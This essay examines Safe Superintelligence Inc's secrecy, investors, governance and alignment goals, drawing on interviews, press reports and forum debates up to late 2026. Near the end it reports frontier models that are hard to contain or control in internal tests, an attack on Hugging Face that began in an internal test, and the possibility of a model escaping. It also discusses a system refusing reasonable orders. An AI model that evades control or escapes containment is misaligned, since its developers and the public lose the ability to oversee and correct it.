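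That last objection is serious, because stopping might hand the lead to a less careful company. Sutskever responded in 2025 by predicting that once AI begins to feel powerful to the people building it, all the companies will become "much more paranoid", fierce competitors will work together on safety, and governments and the public will want to act. Some support for this came in the summer of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for control over the pace of AI development. The signatories wanted government backing for an international effort, which suggests that they didn't expect companies to slow down one at a time.

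A company can still hold back a single model. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. OpenAI set and marked the test itself, and it had already built the model. But outsiders could see that failing had a consequence, and SSI has never given them a chance to see that.

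### An AI that cares for sentient life

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever finally said he thought companies should build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", meaning all beings that can feel. He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. He argued that people feel empathy, even for animals, because they understand others partly with the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which is the most efficient way to do it. An AI might come to care about other feeling beings in the same way.

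This depends on the AI being sentient, on its understanding others by analogy with itself, and on that understanding turning into concern. The human example is also less comforting than it sounds, because Sutskever admitted that human empathy for animals might not be big enough, and humans farm and kill animals in enormous numbers. A superintelligence might relate to humans in roughly the way humans relate to animals.

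Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, trillions and later quadrillions of them. With 8 billion people and 1 trillion sentient AIs, humans would make up about 0.8% of the population the system cared about, and with 1 quadrillion AIs, less than 0.001%. If the system weighed everyone equally, human interests would rarely decide anything. Sutskever conceded that his might not be the best criterion, but he still thought it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also said it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, though he wasn't sure how.

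He also warned that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system cared single-mindedly for sentient life. He suggested that the answer might be to avoid building an agent that pursues reward in the usual way. He gave the examples of humans, who tire of one reward and move on to another, and governments, whose branches check each other.

Windows On Theory had argued nearly the opposite that January, saying that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance" and not about loving humanity. People choose a compliant system's goals, so its safety depends on who gives the orders. Sutskever's system would have its own reasons to refuse a cruel order, but it might also refuse a reasonable one. I don't think either side fully answers "safe for whom?", but engineers can at least test compliance on present-day models.

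Nobody knows how to instil the kind of caring Sutskever has in mind either. He finds it mysterious that evolution made people care so reliably about their social standing, which no sense organ detects the way the nose detects food. He suggested that the genome might mark a place in the brain and make people care about whatever happens there. He then rejected this idea because children who lose half their brain still develop the usual regions in the remaining half.

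In the interview, Sutskever answered part of the question people had asked in 2024 by naming a goal and saying whom it was meant to benefit, neither of which was in the nuclear remark. He did not say how SSI would tell whether a system really cared, or what the company would do if the system did not. Later in the conversation he loosened the goal, saying that the first real superintelligence should "care for sentient life, care for people, democratic, one of those", or some combination.

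He also made the testing problem harder. The superintelligence he described would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and would learn its jobs after release, partly by trial and error. A regulator who licenses a reactor can require the operator to get approval before changing the design, but this system would change itself every day it worked. When Globes reported in August 2026 on the model that SSI was rumoured to be preparing, an expert named Eliabayev said he saw no proof that it would be more secure than other models, and that its constant learning might "change its nature in an unexpected way".

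## Whether the secrecy deserved trust

SSI's founders could have settled some of these arguments by telling people more. In June 2024 they did not name their investors, say how much money they had raised, describe the company's legal structure or publish a research plan. Simon Sharwood of The Register, quoted in *Safe Superintelligence Inc*, found neither the investors nor the business model on the company's website. Hetzner pointed out that the founders had not said whether SSI would cap its investors' returns, as OpenAI did. In the Bloomberg interview, Sutskever declined to name the investors or say how much he had raised. Gross said only that, of all the problems SSI faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them".

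Sutskever was slightly more forthcoming about the research. He said that a safe superintelligence should at least not harm humanity on a large scale, and that he would like it to operate on values such as liberty and democracy, but he did not say how he would achieve this. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his weekly AI newsletter (*AI #69*, 2024) that these statements "tell us nothing meaningful" about how Sutskever would make the system safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that a superintelligence could kill everyone, asked SSI for its alignment plan and offered to listen to any plan he couldn't "shoot down in 120 seconds".

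### Good and bad reasons to keep quiet

There is a decent safety argument for keeping research secret. If SSI found a much more efficient way to train AI and published it, every rival could use the method, including those that did no safety work. Publishing only the safety research would not entirely avoid this risk. Mowshowitz relayed a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that no safety research is free of the risk of speeding up AGI. For example, the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements grew partly out of alignment research, then helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell.

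Companies also keep secrets for ordinary commercial reasons. Mike Knoop, who was helping to launch a million-dollar prize for AI research that month, complained that the laboratories no longer shared their innovations. Mowshowitz replied that Google DeepMind had no reason to tell OpenAI how it got its models to handle longer texts. He also wanted laboratories to guard their secrets much better against foreign spies.

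A company with no launches has less reason to hurry or exaggerate, because it has no customers to impress and no release date to meet. But SSI still had to impress investors and recruits, and it told them superintelligence was within reach.

These arguments justify hiding the research but not the other three things, because no rival can train a better model by learning who SSI's investors are. On LessWrong, people guessed who the investors were. One commenter thought that only "true believers" with enormous sums to spare would finance a company without revenue, and wondered whether the venture capitalist Peter Thiel was one of them. Another doubted it, because Thiel had said in the past that he didn't believe in AI doom.

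The investors named that September were mostly large, conventional venture firms. Sequoia Capital's investment page, *Safe Superintelligence*, confirms that the firm partnered with SSI in 2024, but it describes SSI only with the founders' own line about one goal and one product. Reuters also listed NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross, SSI's chief executive, ran with Nat Friedman. Gross may therefore already have been one of the investors when the founders called them "aligned" with the goal.

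The legal structure mattered more than the names because it determines who can overrule the people in charge. OpenAI's non-profit board had been able to dismiss Altman, if only for a few days. In the September thread, astrange thought SSI "should probably be a public benefit company" if its founders were going to talk the way they did. Directors of such a company must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This protection is modest because usually only shareholders can sue to enforce it, but outsiders would have known what the directors owed to anyone besides the investors.

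### What outsiders might assume

A company that talks about safety gets some credit for it whether or not it does the work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the announcement warned of "safety washing". Real safety work is difficult and may be expensive, so a company that mostly builds more capable AI has a motive to exaggerate how much safety work it does. Publishing its research would let other researchers catch the exaggeration, though the motive would remain.

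Some Hacker News users were willing to accept secrecy for the sake of the goal. In the September thread, xianshou suggested that SSI was the closest thing in modern times to the Manhattan Project. paxys answered, "Minus the urgency," and listed other things SSI lacked, including public ownership and accountability. The user digging thought accountability was odd to bring up, because the government had hidden the bomb even from Congress. HPMOR similarly noted that the Manhattan Project had not publicly declared its goals or target dates either. pclmulqdq replied that there was no sign SSI had any of these things, in public or in private.

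I think pclmulqdq made the stronger argument here. The Manhattan Project hid its work from the public, but the people running it answered to an elected president, and a few congressional leaders learned of it in 1944. Nobody outside SSI knew whether its founders answered to anyone.

The bomb also illustrates how secrecy can mislead rivals. Many of the scientists who pressed for it feared that Germany was ahead. Germany had given up on a full-scale effort in 1942, but the Allies found no convincing evidence of this until late 1944. By then the American project was too far along to stop easily. The commenter digging recalled that several scientists left in protest once they knew, but Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have done so.

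On LessWrong, people disagreed about whether SSI would have a similar effect. One commenter argued that SSI would do less to drive the race between laboratories because it would release nothing along the way, whereas a visible launch pushes competitors to match it. Another warned that rivals might fear SSI was ahead, but thought the first argument was probably more correct.

For 2024 that seems right. SSI was still tiny, and there is no public sign that any rival sped up because of it. The worry has become more serious since Nvidia agreed to help SSI expand its computing power tenfold, because a lab with a lot of hardware and no visible results could be much further along than outsiders know.

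### Judging the founders instead

People judged the founders because nobody could examine the work. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no reason to trust Sutskever's promise to resist commercial pressure after he had helped to legitimise Altman's return to OpenAI. The reader argued that the board's resolve would have been much stronger if Sutskever had held out. Someone replied that, judging from public documents, the pressure on him had been more societal than commercial, but agreed with the spirit of the criticism.

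The two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. Sutskever said publicly that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it, which suggests he was worried about his colleagues. Many of those colleagues also had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. In either case, he gave in when nearly everyone around him wanted the same thing, and he would probably face that pressure again if he had to stop work on an almost finished superintelligence. One LessWrong commenter said that running SSI safely would take a lot of moral integrity and courage, and that the board episode suggested Sutskever did not have enough of either. The commenter was tentative about this, having seen only the public side of events.

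OpenAI's board had accused Altman of being less than candid, and another LessWrong commenter asked whether the same was true of Sutskever. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". A month later he announced a competitor. The commenter asked why anyone should believe what he now said about SSI.

People often write politely when they leave a job, and OpenAI gave its staff an unusually strong reason to do so. Hetzner recounts that departing employees had faced agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. It isn't publicly known whether this influenced Sutskever's message. The message is poor evidence that he deceived anyone, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on his public statements.

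Gross was harder to judge because he had said less. A third reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, who disclosed a grant of about $10,000 from him in 2019, wrote that beyond the announcement his thoughts on AI safety were "at best unclear". Gross had written an article called *The Climate Justice of AI Safety* and discussed the subject once or twice on a podcast, but people interested in AI safety knew him mainly as an investor. The reader wanted both Gross and Levy to clarify their positions and say whether they objected only to short-term commercial pressure and still hoped to profit immensely from AGI. Neither founder answered in the discussion.

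Gross left SSI at the end of June 2025. The encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence* dates his move to Meta Superintelligence Labs to July and reports that Sutskever then took over as chief executive. Gross had offered recruits the chance to work on superintelligence "and nothing else", but he stayed for about a year before joining a much larger company with products to sell. That doesn't prove he changed his mind about safety. His move also exposed a limit of SSI's secrecy, since a departing chief executive knows the plans a company keeps off the internet.

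Another reader of the forum was troubled by the pattern of safer breakaways turning into competitors. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, is an obvious example. A LessWrong commenter similarly complained that every noteworthy AI safety company had SSI's plan of advancing capabilities while keeping safety ahead, but then wondered whether only companies that concentrated on capabilities became noteworthy. If so, the pattern is less universal than it looks, because people forget the small organisations that stuck to safety research. SSI's fundraising made it noteworthy very quickly. It competed with the big laboratories for researchers, chips and money, though not yet for customers.

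### Closed doors

SSI became more secretive as it grew more valuable. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the offices for an interview. The company discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning SSI on LinkedIn. Sutskever had told associates that he was not using the methods he and his colleagues had developed at OpenAI, and that his new approach showed early signs of promise.

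Sutskever told the public little else. In November 2025 he told Patel that current AI systems would continue to lack something important and that SSI was working on it, but that he couldn't disclose the details. By December 2026 there was still no sign of a published paper from the company.

After the Patel interview, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called this secrecy "a bit lame". The commenter argued that a researcher can describe an idea in general terms without revealing how to build it, and that few ideas are so good that an outline alone would let competitors steal the advantage. The commenter guessed that SSI had no fantastic ideas that OpenAI and DeepMind lacked, and that secrecy was as useful for hiding this as for protecting any trade secrets.

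To show how long research can take to pay off, the same commenter pointed out that DeepMind was ten years old before it made an AI model of major practical use, the protein-structure program AlphaFold. But DeepMind published throughout those years, including papers on a program that learned to play Atari games in 2013 and one that beat a professional at Go in 2016. Outsiders could follow its progress without buying anything from it. SSI could also have published research without selling products, so its promise to avoid commercial distractions doesn't explain why it published nothing.

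SSI eventually showed its research to one outsider, Nvidia. According to the companies' joint announcement of July 2026, Nvidia invested after obtaining "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised Sutskever's past discoveries and said he was excited to see what SSI would discover next, but he did not describe anything he had seen.

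Nvidia's decision makes it less likely that SSI had no promising research. Nvidia's engineers know a great deal about training large models, and they presumably saw something that looked worth the hardware. But Nvidia also had chips to sell, and a method can merit more computing power without producing safe AI. The companies called SSI's research direction a route to "robustly aligned" AI but published nothing that would let anyone else judge that claim.

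The deal weakened one excuse for secrecy, that outside review would expose SSI's methods to rivals. If SSI could let a chipmaker examine its research in confidence, it could let independent safety researchers do the same. It has not announced any such review.

In a LessWrong discussion of the deal, one commenter hoped SSI would share its alignment strategy before it released a superintelligence. Another predicted that it would release an underwhelming product to try to stay relevant. A third doubted that this would help, writing that most people assumed SSI would probably never produce anything useful but might produce something very important. A weak product, the commenter argued, would make the important outcome look much less likely. That gives the company a reason to stay quiet even if its research is going badly, because investors can keep valuing it for that possibility as long as nobody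 can see the results.

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared the day after the Nvidia announcement, and senior people from SSI were among the signatories. Their signatures were a rare public sign of what anyone at SSI thought about the race, though they didn't commit the company to anything.

### Models that never leave the building

In November 2026, an argument at two larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, raised a question that had applied to SSI from the start. Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which both companies had found hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use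 only.

Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it and gives engineers time to study it before millions of people depend on it. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The July attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic, since it began in an internal test. An internal model may even have more opportunity to do damage than a released one, if its makers give it access to their code and computers so it can help with research.

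In the September thread, trashtester predicted that whoever developed superintelligence first would keep it for private advantage. trashtester's example was Elon Musk's xAI, which might use one to perfect self-driving cars and robots and to gain leverage over the political system, while selling the public something weaker. Even with the gradual release that Sutskever has promised, SSI would at first have a superintelligence to itself, and under the straight shot outsiders would have had no earlier models to help them judge its behavior.

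As far as outsiders know, SSI has kept all its models internal. It has not published how it contains or tests them. If one escaped, the public might well hear about it first from the victim, as it did in July.
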